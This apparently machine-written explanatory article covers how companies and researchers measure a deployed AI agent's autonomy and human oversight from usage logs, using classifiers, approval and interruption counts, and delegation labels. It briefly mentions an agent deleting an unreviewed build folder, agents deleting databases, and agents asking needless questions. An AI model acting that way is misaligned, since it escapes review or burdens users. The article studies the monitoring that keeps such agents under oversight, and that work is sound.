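# Monitoring a deployed AI agent's autonomy by classifying its usage logs

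## What usage logs record and what autonomy means in them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. Companies that supply agents store records of what the agents do, and some label these records to estimate how much work people hand over entirely and how much they still steer or check. The usual result is an automated share, the fraction of logged items that people handed over entirely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argues for collecting this figure on the grounds that tests before release can show what an agent is capable of but not how much freedom people give it afterwards. The same records, collected month after month, might also reveal drift, a change over time in how much an agent does without human steering or review.

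### One task in the log

In an invented but ordinary case, a developer asks a coding agent to fix an invoice page that leaves out the last day of each month, and to add a test. The agent opens several files and finds the faulty line. A permission prompt appears before it changes the file, and the developer clicks yes. The agent then edits the file, writes the test, deletes an old build folder that was in the way, runs the tests and commits the change, which saves it in the project's history. All of this takes three minutes. That afternoon, a colleague reads the change on the firm's code-hosting site and accepts it.

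A tool call is an action the agent takes through software. Suppose the agent made twelve in this task. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, asks a question or is interrupted. This task took one turn, if a permission prompt counts as a pause within a turn rather than its end. The usage log stores the messages, tool calls, approvals, interruptions, timestamps and results. A colleague reviewed the result, but the task was still fully delegated because nobody gave the agent further directions or wrote any of the code. If the developer had stopped the agent halfway and told it to use a different date library, the task would have been human-assisted.

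Anthropic publishes a list of the events that customers can export from Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code logs the time and length of each prompt but hides the text unless an administrator turns it on. It logs each permission decision as "accept" or "reject", along with the source of the decision, and records how long each completed tool call took and whether it succeeded. It also counts the agent's commits and pull requests. All events that follow from a single prompt share an identifier.

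An "accept" can be logged without anyone being asked. If the source is "config", the decision was automatic, based on a company policy, a rule the user saved earlier, the current permission mode or the harmlessness of the tool, and the event does not show which of these applied. In the invoice task, the click on yes appears as the user's decision. The deletion of the build folder matched a rule that the developer had saved weeks before, so it appears as an "accept" from "config". Claude Code also logs a prompt event for turns that it starts on its own, so a prompt event does not always mean that a person typed something.

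Many agent logs hold less than this. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and found that logs commonly record inputs, outputs and timings, but much more rarely record what an agent had permission to do. They also warn that even a detailed log may not be sufficient evidence. In the invoice task, for example, the colleague's review took place on another website and left nothing in the agent's log. The review also missed the agent's deletion of a build folder, because the deletion was not part of the code change that the colleague read. The deletion was therefore an unreviewed action, one that took effect without any person checking it before or after, even though the colleague reviewed the task's result.

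### What to count

Readers can interpret an automated share only if they know what was counted. On a chat site, the obvious unit is the conversation, a single thread of messages. For an agent, the counterpart is the session, which is everything stored under one session identifier. In Claude Code, a session roughly matches a conversation because clearing the thread starts a new identifier. Turns and tool calls are smaller units. A code change, such as a commit, is a different kind of unit because it is part of the work produced, not part of the exchange.

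Suppose the developer ran three more sessions on the day of the invoice fix. In one, the agent upgraded a software library in a single long run. In the other two, the developer stepped in repeatedly and ended up writing the database fix by hand.

| Session | Turns | Tool calls | Code changes | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fix | 1 | 12 | 1 | fully delegated |
| Library upgrade | 1 | 120 | 1 | fully delegated |
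| Page redesign | 8 | 40 | 3 | human-assisted |
| Slow database query | 6 | 28 | 1 | human-assisted |
| Automated share (50% of sessions) | 12.5% | 66% | 33% | |

Every turn, tool call and code change here takes the label of its session, and all the labels are correct, but the shares still range from an eighth to two thirds depending on which unit is counted. Each correction starts a new turn, so counting turns gives extra weight to the work that people supervised most. Long unattended runs make many tool calls, so counting tool calls has the opposite effect. Labelling each turn without its context would change the shares again, because a turn that ran without interruption looks fully delegated even if the user complains about it in the next message.

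Real logs also contain far more tool calls than prompts, and far more prompts than sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to publish. It contains more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, or roughly 13 prompts and 110 tool calls per session. Converting from one unit to another is often impossible, because a session can produce several commits and a commit can draw on several sessions. The researchers could match committed lines to sessions unambiguously in only 47.7 percent of sessions. Some work is missing from the dataset because developers who discard everything the agent produced usually don't publish the session.

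The choice of unit often depends on what a company can observe. Anthropic can trace whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. When other firms build agents on Claude through the API, Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests into sessions, so it analyses single tool calls. A sample of tool calls over-represents deployments that need many steps, which is acceptable for measuring how much agents do but misleading for measuring how often people delegate tasks to them.

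### Four things a person can do

A label such as "autonomous" tends not to distinguish between four human roles: choosing the task, steering the work, approving actions and reviewing the result. In the invoice case, the developer chose the task and approved one edit, the colleague reviewed the result, and nobody steered the work. In other cases, a developer may steer an agent closely for an hour and then ship the code without reading it. If an agent picks the next bug from a list every night, nobody chooses its particular tasks, but a team may still read every change in the morning.

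Delegation (who does the work) therefore varies separately from review (who would catch a mistake in it). A rising automated share is evidence about delegation, but by itself it doesn't show whether people check more or less than before.

The same sessions can look mostly steered by people or mostly automated, depending on which decisions are counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a language model to list the meaningful decisions in each session and credit each to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions settle the goal, the general approach and when the work is finished; execution decisions settle details such as which files to edit and which commands to run. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions. The share of code the agent writes is also a poor measure of how much the user steers.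 In 41 percent of the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code, yet users in those sessions corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported failures after nearly half of their prompts.

### Autonomy as design, as capacity and as practice

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. They illustrate the five levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. An *operator* does the research and calls on the agent for a search query or a summary. A *collaborator* edits the agent's plan, does the data analysis, leaves the reading to the agent and can take control at any time. A *consultant* gives advice while the agent plans and carries out the research. The agent asks what to explore, and the user can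 comment or pause it but may be unable to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or needs a signature, for example at a login screen. An *observer* can only watch the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues keep the model, the tools and the computer the same at all five levels to illustrate their view that developers choose an agent's autonomy, and that it is not a by-product of capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without user involvement. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent that can only use a calculator, but runs all day in the background unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

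Others define autonomy differently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, defines it as the capacity to operate without external guidance, an ability that could be tested in a laboratory. Anthropic uses the word informally for how far an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, and treats autonomy as emerging in each deployment from the model, the user and the product together.

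Usage logs bear most directly on autonomy in Anthropic's sense, because they record what agents do in practice. They are weak evidence of an agent's capacity for autonomy, since a low automated share may reflect cautious users or a default like Claude Code's, which requires approval for each action until the user turns on auto-approve. That setting also complicates the claim that developers decide how autonomous an agent is, because the developer leaves much of that decision to the user.

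Inferring the design from a log is also hard because, when an agent finishes a task without interruption, the record may look the same whether or not the user could have stepped in. Feng and colleagues propose determining an agent's level by experiment instead, using what they call "assisted evaluation". Testers first run the agent alone on a set of tasks, then add human involvement step by step until its success rate passes a chosen threshold. This would measure how much help the agent needs, whereas a usage log records only the help that people happened to give.

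### What a classifier does with a log

A classifier is a program that labels log entries, which can number in the millions. For judgements about autonomy, it is usually a language model with written instructions. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from the British and American government AI institutes and elsewhere, describes how to build one. The analyst decides what the model will receive (a message, a tool call or a whole transcript), chooses a set of labels, and writes a rubric that defines each label with examples of what does and does not qualify. For the invoice task, the rubric might specify "fully delegated" if no human message after the request changed the work, "human-assisted" if one did, and "cannot tell" if that is unclear. The model returns a label, preferably after giving an explanation and citing the passages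 it relied on.

Simple text searches are cheaper than language models, but they miss too much. Dubois and colleagues first searched for agents' refusals of tasks using words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". The search missed clear refusals in other wording, so they switched to a language model with four defined categories. Language models also make mistakes, such as carrying out the task in the transcript instead of grading it, or reporting content that is not there. In the guide's method, people therefore label a sample, the validation set, without seeing the classifier's answers. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the classifier's sensitivity (the share of fully delegated items it labels correctly) and specificity (the share of human-assisted items it labels correctly).

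Companies' privacy rules often forbid reading transcripts by hand, which the guide treats as essential. Anthropic calls privacy a crucial obstacle to understanding how people use its models, and its tool Clio is designed so that no human reviewer needs to read raw conversations (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). The programmer Simon Willison (2024) explains that Claude summarises the conversations, groups the summaries into clusters and analyses the clusters, with the aim of filtering out personal details long before staff see anything.

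These privacy protections make autonomy harder to measure. In its study of agents, Anthropic dropped clusters that came from too few customers or too few distinct tool calls, so a rare and unusually autonomous use could be missing from the results. Staff could not inspect the underlying data to see whether a label was right, so they checked the classifier against internal data where they could. Labels can also be checked against automatic counts. In the study of planning and execution decisions, Anthropic telemetry showed changed lines in more than 90 percent of the sessions that the classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code. This kind of check works for activity that leaves a trace in the telemetry, such as code changes and interruptions, but not for a person silently reading the agent's output.

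Baumann and colleagues could compare their classifiers with human labels because they used sessions that developers had agreed to make public. But those developers are early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the code repository of the company that makes it, so the sample may not represent developers in general.

Researchers and companies disagree about which part of a log should count as evidence of autonomy. Some judge from the text of the exchange how much of the task the user handed over. Others count recorded acts of supervision, such as approvals and interruptions. A third group starts with finished work and estimates how much of it no person steered. Sceptics say none of these methods can settle the matter, because logs cannot show whether anyone reviewed the work. The four groups also disagree about how far classifier error distorts the automated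 share, how anyone could set a threshold on that share, and whether logs can reveal an agent's drift toward acting without human review.

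## Labelling conversations by how much of the task the user hands over

Delegation usually starts with a written request, so the conversation text is an obvious place to look for it. A user who types "translate this contract" and leaves has handed over more of the task than one who asks for a draft and reworks it paragraph by paragraph. A reader can tell the two conversations apart without knowing anything about the product.

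The main advantage of labelling text is that nearly every product stores messages, so an analyst can ask the same question about a poem, a spreadsheet formula and a bug fix. The approvals and interruptions that Anthropic counted in its study of agent autonomy exist only where software records them, and an ordinary chat site has neither. Text also preserves differences that event counts lose. Two sessions with five prompts each have the same count, even if one user pasted in error messages and the other changed the design. An analyst can also repeat the labelling by applying the same written instructions to next year's conversations, or run a different model over this year's to see how much the answer depends on the model.

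Anthropic has worked this way since early 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude for work.

### How the Economic Index labels a conversation

In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) took one million conversations from 16 to 23 December 2024 on the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat site, excluding business customers. A small Claude model judged whether each conversation possibly involved an occupational task. Claude then assigned each conversation that passed to one of five patterns, with instructions to focus on how the person structures requests and engages with the assistant.

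| Pattern | What the user does | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the whole task with minimal interaction | Asks Claude to format a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly reports what happened when the output was used | Pastes in one error message, then another | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines what Claude produced | Asks for concrete metrics in a draft marketing strategy | Augmentation |
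| Learning | Seeks an explanation | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Submits a database query for review | Augmentation |

If a conversation shows several patterns, the model must pick the most frequent one. It writes two or three sentences of reasoning before it answers, and it can answer "None" if the pattern is unclear.

The last step is to add up the labels, both for the whole sample and for each task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of nearly 20,000 work tasks. To protect privacy, Handa and colleagues dropped any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. They classified 43 percent of conversations as automation and 57 percent as augmentation. Anthropic (2025) published the breakdown when it announced the Index: 27.8 percent directive, 14.8 percent feedback loop, 31.3 percent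 task iteration, 23.3 percent learning and 2.8 percent validation.

"Automation" in this sense is broader than full delegation, because it includes feedback loops, in which the user keeps contributing information during the work. "Augmentation" is also broader than human assistance, because it includes learning conversations. Someone who asks how neural networks work is not steering a task and may have no task to hand over. The directive share is therefore the closest match to the share of conversations that are automated, but it depends on which other conversations are counted. With the same labels, excluding the learning conversations would raise it from 28 to 36 percent.

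Handa and colleagues checked the labels on 150 conversations by hand and judged that 90.7 percent had the best of the five labels. Because the sample is small, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. The conversations came from users who had submitted feedback, since Anthropic's privacy policy allows staff to read such conversations, and these users may not be typical. The raters were also judging labels that Claude had already assigned, rather than labelling blind as Dubois and colleagues recommend, so they may have been inclined to accept a plausible label.

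### The automated share since December 2024

By August 2025, directive use had risen from 27 to 39 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, and automation had overtaken augmentation for the first time. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, suggested that the models had improved, users had grown more confident in delegating, or both. By November 2025, directive use had fallen back to 32 percent and automation was at 45 percent, according to Anthropic's January report *Economic primitives* (2026).

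| Conversations from | Directive | Feedback loop | All automation | Augmentation | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 27% | 14% | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| August 2025 | 39% | 10% | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| November 2025 | 32% | 13% | 45% | 52% | 3% |

The first row shows 41 percent automation, while the original paper reported 43. The five percentages in the original breakdown add up to 100, which implies that it left out conversations labelled "None", whereas the later reports include them. Few conversations receive that label, even though the model's original instructions were to use it liberally.

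Between August and November, directive use fell by seven points, but total automation, which combines directive use and feedback loops, fell by only four. Feedback loops therefore seem to have risen.

The sample and the classifier changed too. The first sample covered the Free and Pro plans, and the November sample also included Max, a more expensive plan. Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than the Sonnet 3.7 used for the previous report. When they ran Sonnet 3.7 on the same conversations, the automation share was 45 percent instead of 49. Directive use still rose significantly under the older model, and across many kinds of occupation, so the increase was probably real. The later four-point fall in automation is harder to interpret because Anthropic switched models again for November, to Sonnet 4.5, and the fall is no larger than the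 gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Anthropic describes such effects as modest and suggests that new features, including file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged more collaborative use.

In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) found a slight further increase in augmentation on Claude.ai in a sample from 5 to 12 February 2026. The marketing news site PPC Land puts augmentation's share at 53 percent.

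The automated share is much higher on the API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software, than on Claude.ai. In the August 2025 data, 77 percent of API transcripts showed automation and 12 percent augmentation. The API chapter of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) also found that automation was the more common pattern for 97 percent of tasks on the API, against 47 percent on Claude.ai. In November, about three quarters of API transcripts were still automated, and 64 percent were directive.

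Part of this gap arises because Anthropic cannot join API requests into sessions, so each API record is a single request and its response. Suppose a user of a company's writing tool asks for a product description, dislikes it and asks for a shorter one. On Claude.ai this would be one conversation, probably labelled task iteration. On the API it could be two records that both look directive. Businesses surely do automate more through the API, since many of these requests come from programs running unattended, but the API's 77 percent is a share of requests, while Claude.ai's 49 percent is a share of conversations.

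The API figure can be unstable. In the February 2026 data, API automation "decreased sharply", according to Anthropic, while Claude Code grew to a large part of the sampled traffic. Claude Code splits a coding job into smaller API calls, and the classifier labels each call separately. A call that asks what a file does might be labelled as learning even if it is one step in a repair that the user handed over completely. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

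The June 2026 edition appears to be the latest, since Anthropic last updated the Index's dashboard on 26 June. The edition's main text gives no overall automated share to add to the table. Anthropic says there that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because more and more sessions are long agentic tasks. The edition combines data from chat and Cowork, an agent product, and uses a continuous sample instead of the seven-day snapshots in earlier editions.

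The June edition gives some evidence that the labels reflect something real outside the transcript. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to labels on up to 20 of each person's sessions. Users with a higher share of automated sessions said AI could do more of their work entirely on its own. The result provides little evidence about whether they check what the AI does.

### How many decisions the user leaves to Claude

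A user can delegate a task fully and still leave the AI very little to decide. *Economic primitives* gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but requires few choices. Anthropic therefore added a separate rating of AI autonomy, from 1 to 5, for how much decision-making the user delegates. In November 2025, API transcripts were far more automated than Claude.ai conversations, but Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. A company that tracked only the automated share could mistake an increase in routine translation for users delegating more decisions.

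The June edition used the autonomy rating to compare products. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat and Cowork conversations. About a third of the difference came from people using Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest from people delegating more when producing the same things. Producing a blog post or article took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but a median of one human prompt in Claude Code. Among conversations that used Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher, so the product seems to matter more than the model.

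Anthropic's study of expertise in Claude Code covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It gives each session two scores, for the user's share of planning decisions and of execution decisions. Two scores suit long agent sessions better than a single label, because a user can specify the goal in detail and leave the rest to the agent.

Checking these labels is harder than checking what kind of work a session contains. Telemetry can show whether code changed, but it does not record who proposed a design, so the evidence for the decision labels is indirect. In sessions where users made over 80 percent of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. Where Claude made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, it took about 16. This pattern is expected if the labels are roughly right, but it cannot show that users make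 70 percent of the planning decisions rather than 60. Anthropic also found that its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on the majority of sessions. However, two models can share mistakes, and Anthropic warns that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

The study also rated users' expertise in the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who corrected whom. A typical novice prompt set off five actions and about 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt set off 12 actions and 3,200 words. Under a strict measure of success, which required hard evidence such as passing tests or committed work, about 15 percent of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28 to 33 percent of sessions rated intermediate or higher. Users who handed over more work per instruction therefore also tended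 to get better results. The expertise and success ratings came from the same transcripts, which may exaggerate the link, since a user who sounds competent may also sound successful.

The study leaves out non-interactive use, in which software or a schedule starts the agent and no person takes part. Anthropic describes this as a substantial share of activity. These sessions would likely involve the most delegation, so the averages probably understate how many decisions people leave to Claude Code overall.

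### One email, two labels

Suppose someone pastes in an email, asks Claude to edit it, reads the new version and writes "make it more casual". Claude revises it again, and the conversation ends.

Under the instructions that Handa and colleagues published, this conversation is most naturally task iteration, which counts as augmentation. The instructions reserve the feedback loop for users who mainly pass on "feedback from the environment", such as an error message. Here the user read the draft and refined it, with no response from the environment. However, Anthropic's June 2026 edition uses almost the same exchange as its example of a feedback loop, which counts as automation. That fits the looser description in the reports since September 2025, in which users automate a task and give feedback "as needed".

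Both readings are reasonable. Claude wrote every word of the new version, but the user decided how it should sound. A description in a report may also be looser than the instructions the classifier receives. But if a fifth of the task-iteration conversations in the first sample were of this kind, moving them to the feedback loop would raise automation from 43 to 49 percent. The directive share would stay the same, which is a good reason to publish all five patterns alongside the total.

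How to resolve such a case depends on what the labels are for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that the evidence an analysis needs depends on its goal. Someone looking for agents that deleted a database needs only a handful of confirmed incidents. People can check each hit by hand, so the classifier should above all avoid missing any. Estimating the share of conversations that are automated is more demanding, because false alarms and misses both change the estimate and there are far too many hits to check.

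Dubois and colleagues advise analysts to turn a broad question into specific signals, and to decide whether each signal belongs to a message, a whole transcript or a population of transcripts. For full delegation, the message-level signal might be whether a follow-up expresses a preference or correction, or only reports what happened. A transcript-level rule could then label the task human-assisted if any follow-up expresses a preference or correction. Under this rule, the email task is human-assisted because "make it more casual" is a preference. So is a coding session in which the user pasted in ten error messages and redesigned the program once, which could be labelled automation if analysts chose the most frequent pattern instead.

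New rules create new borderline cases, such as "It crashes on empty names, so just skip them", which both reports an error and makes a decision. To find such cases before the full run, Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" category with a required explanation, asking the model for its confidence, or comparing several models' answers. They also recommend reading transcripts of very different lengths and oversampling rare but important types. For delegation, that would mean reading some of the longest agent sessions, where a single correction is easy to miss.

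Anthropic reports that it tested the measures in *Economic primitives* by drafting several versions of each and comparing them with a human researcher's ratings on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. For API traffic, it used internal and synthetic examples. It revised or dropped the versions that did poorly. More elaborate instructions did not always help, and a simple classifier matched the human ratings of task success more closely than a nuanced one. Asking the model to reason before answering helped substantially with only three measures, one of which was AI autonomy.

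Anthropic claims only "directional accuracy" for the nine classifiers it kept, meaning that they should rank one kind of task above another correctly even if the exact values are off. That is enough to show that people delegate more in Claude Code than in chat, but not to establish that a change of two or three points between reports is real. Running two defensible sets of instructions over the same conversations and publishing both shares would take little extra work and would show readers how much the result depends on the wording.

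### Checks that happen outside the conversation

The main objection to this labelling is that a user who makes a short request may still oversee the work. Anthropic acknowledged when it launched the Index that a user who asks for a full memo will appear to have automated the task, even if they then spend an hour editing the memo in a word processor. Handa and colleagues add that they cannot tell whether people fact-check Claude's answers against other sources or use them only for inspiration, and they suspect that the true share of augmentation may be higher than they measured.

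Agents make the problem worse, because nobody can read everything they produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read all the output of their Claude agents. Employees have responded by building tools to make the agents' work visible and by monitoring whole pipelines of agents. Someone who does this may start a job with one line and then watch it closely on a dashboard. A classifier that reads only the conversation would not detect that monitoring.

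The labels measure only how much work users hand to the AI, and the conversation text is good evidence of that. A user who asks for a memo has handed over the writing, even if they edit the memo later. The expertise study also gives some reason not to equate delegation with carelessness, since the users who set off the longest chains of actions were often those who knew best what to ask Claude to check.

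Accepting this reply means giving up most of the claim that the labels measure oversight. A trend could still be informative if people's checking habits stayed the same, but Wilmers and colleagues describe a change in those habits. The labels can also overstate oversight, since a developer who steers an agent closely and then ships the code unread will appear in the data as a close collaborator.

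## Measuring supervision through approvals, interruptions and signs of human involvement

Two developers can give a coding agent the same request and supervise it very differently. One reads every proposed edit before allowing it, while the other turns on auto-approve and leaves. A classifier based on how much of the task the request delegates would give both sessions the same label. Their logs differ, however, because only the first contains permission decisions made by a person.

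Approvals and interruptions are worth counting because they are closer to what people want to know about oversight, which is whether someone could have stopped the agent and sometimes did. Counts also leave less room for interpretation, because whether a user interrupted the agent doesn't depend on how an analyst words a rubric. Software can count interruptions across millions of sessions without a person or a model reading any private text. If a product doesn't record these events, an analyst can ask a model to look for signs of human involvement in the text that accompanies each action, but this has the same problems as other uses of a classifier. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used both methods.

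### Whole sessions or single tool calls

The study used Claude Code for depth and the public API for breadth. Anthropic could trace whole sessions in Claude Code, but it is a single product that people use overwhelmingly for programming. The API serves thousands of customers whose agents do many kinds of work, and Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from it. Software engineering still accounted for nearly half of those calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

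Each API call came with its context, such as the customer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. If an agent issued refunds for a shop, the sample might contain one refund and the complaint that led to it, but Anthropic could not tell whether the agent had issued forty other refunds that hour.

The study gives no single figure for the share of work that is automated, because its figures on running time, approvals and interruptions are based on turns or sessions in Claude Code, while its figures on human involvement are based on tool calls on the API.

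### How long Claude Code runs before it stops

The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline: the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have swapped hobby projects for more tightly defined work.

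The rise was smooth, and Anthropic argues that if better models were the only cause, it should have jumped at each release. Anthropic therefore infers that users were also building trust and trying more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. Later data fit this argument less well. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, an analysis of Claude Code telemetry from client companies, separates the longest turns by model. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 99.9th percentile stayed at around 70 to 100 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.7, it went above 150 minutes in the first weeks and settled near 90. One release can't overturn the earlier pattern, but it suggests that a new model can abruptly change how long the longest turns last, at least for a while.

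Turn length is a loose proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. The same work takes less time when the model is faster or the agent splits the job among several subagents. Anthropic's Fast Mode generates output 2.5 times as quickly, so a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating text would shrink to 18 minutes with no change in how the user supervised it. Waiting makes turns longer. Jellyfish Research found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process, and another that did little except run a scheduled check every ten minutes.

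A long turn also doesn't show that the user was away. Jellyfish Research tried to measure this by calculating the share of each turn's time in which a person was active. The share was 30 percent or less in 83 percent of the longest turns, compared with 9 percent of ordinary turns. Turn length alone could explain most of this difference, because a minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about one percent of a 90-minute turn. A developer who watches the screen for the other 89 minutes without typing is counted as inactive for that time.

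Anthropic nevertheless concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison with a 45-minute turn is weak because, as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent may need far less. Anthropic's internal data are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. These changes are equally consistent with employees gradually giving the models more of the autonomy they could already handle and with the models simply improving and needing less help.

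### Approvals and interruptions as users gain experience

In the study's best-known result, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions.

Users who let the agent act without asking also interrupt it more often. Anthropic attributes this to a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers the same explanation and cites the figures as evidence that oversight "shifts in form, rather than disappears". The Decoder, in *AI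 agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, was more skeptical, pointing out that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because half of all turns end within 45 seconds and a good supervisor has no reason to interrupt work that is going well.

A more serious difficulty is that interruptions are a mixed bag. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by cause. In 32 percent of cases the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 5 percent to change the requirements. Those are clearly steering. But in 17 percent Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, in 7 percent the user already had enough help, and in another 7 percent the user wanted to take the next step personally. Someone who stops an agent because it has frozen is certainly present, but is not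 correcting its work. (The published list leaves out the less common reasons, so the percentages do not add up to 100.)

Interruption counts also miss most of users' steering. Baumann and colleagues repeated several of Anthropic's measurements on the public Claude Code sessions in their dataset. Users interrupted 4.5 percent of turns, but after about 46 percent of prompts they let the agent finish and then objected in the next message. The 46 percent figure comes from a classifier that agreed with the researchers' labels on only 79 of 100 test messages when the choice was between objection and no objection, while two human annotators agreed with each other on 94 percent. Even so, no plausible error rate would bring the figure down to 4.5 percent.

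A company that counted only interruptions would therefore classify many human-assisted tasks as fully delegated. The follow-up messages contain evidence of this help, which is a reason to combine event counts with the conversation labels that the counts were meant to replace.

### When the agent stops to ask

People also steer an agent by answering its questions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), to clarify a vague request (13 percent), to ask for missing credentials or access (12 percent) and to get approval before acting (11 percent).

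Anthropic presents these pauses as a form of oversight, which is true to some extent. A user who chooses among three designs contributes to the work, but pasting in a password mostly just lets the agent continue. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent presents a plan before it acts, may affect the count.

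Baumann and colleagues found the opposite, with people interrupting Claude Code more often than it asked for clarification. It asked in only about 3 percent of turns, while interruptions ranged from 3.5 to 5.2 percent depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Their data come from developers who publish their sessions, and these developers may differ from Claude Code's users in general. The result may also depend on how they defined a request for clarification. They illustrate these requests with a dedicated tool that Claude uses to put structured questions to the user. If they counted only uses of that tool, they would have missed a turn that ended with "Should I also update the tests?" in ordinary text. It is therefore too early to generalise the claim that Claude stops itself more often than people stop it.

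### Looking for a person in a single tool call

The API sample had no interruptions to count. Anthropic instead had Claude read each tool call in its context and estimate whether a person was involved, whether the agent had safeguards, whether the action was reversible and how complex the goal was. Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10.

By these estimates, 73 percent of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way, and 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Restricted permissions count as a safeguard, so the 80 percent figure should not be read as a measure of supervision. An agent that can read a database but not change it is safer even if nobody ever looks at what it does.

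In a sample of this size, 0.8 percent is still about 8,000 irreversible actions. For oversight, the most important figure is how many of them had no human involved. The three published percentages don't show this because they are separate totals. Nearly all of the irreversible actions might have had a human involved, or hardly any.

The scores for risk and autonomy are rougher because Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each point on the scales and relied on Claude's general judgement. It therefore treats the scores as a way to compare actions, and it averaged them over groups of similar calls. Routine checks that a system was still running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records on request scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic suspects that many of those that did were security tests. It also could not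 tell whether an agent that appeared to trade cryptocurrency was moving real money.

Human involvement was lower on more complex tasks. Claude detected it in 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. It could not check the second explanation on the API, where it has no measure of users' experience.

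### Mistakes in one direction

Anthropic checked some of these labels by hand. Claude's labels were nearly always right when they said no human was involved, but sometimes wrong when they said one was, because transcripts often contain text written by people who are not directing the agent. For example, an agent that moderates a forum reads messages from its users, and a classifier can mistake the author of an abusive post for the agent's supervisor.

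The 73 percent figure is an upper bound because the classifier labels some calls "human involved" when no human was involved, and almost never makes the opposite error. The true share is lower, but calculating how much lower would require the classifier's error rates. Anthropic's article gives no rates, and describes the error as happening "sometimes" in one footnote and "often" in another. The bound also applies only to involvement that Claude could have detected from the context, since a customer's staff may review the agent's work later in another system.

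Because the error is one-sided, the "no human" labels are the reliable ones. The figure is therefore poor support for the claim that people supervise about three quarters of agent actions, but it better supports the claim that a substantial minority of actions have no apparent supervisor.
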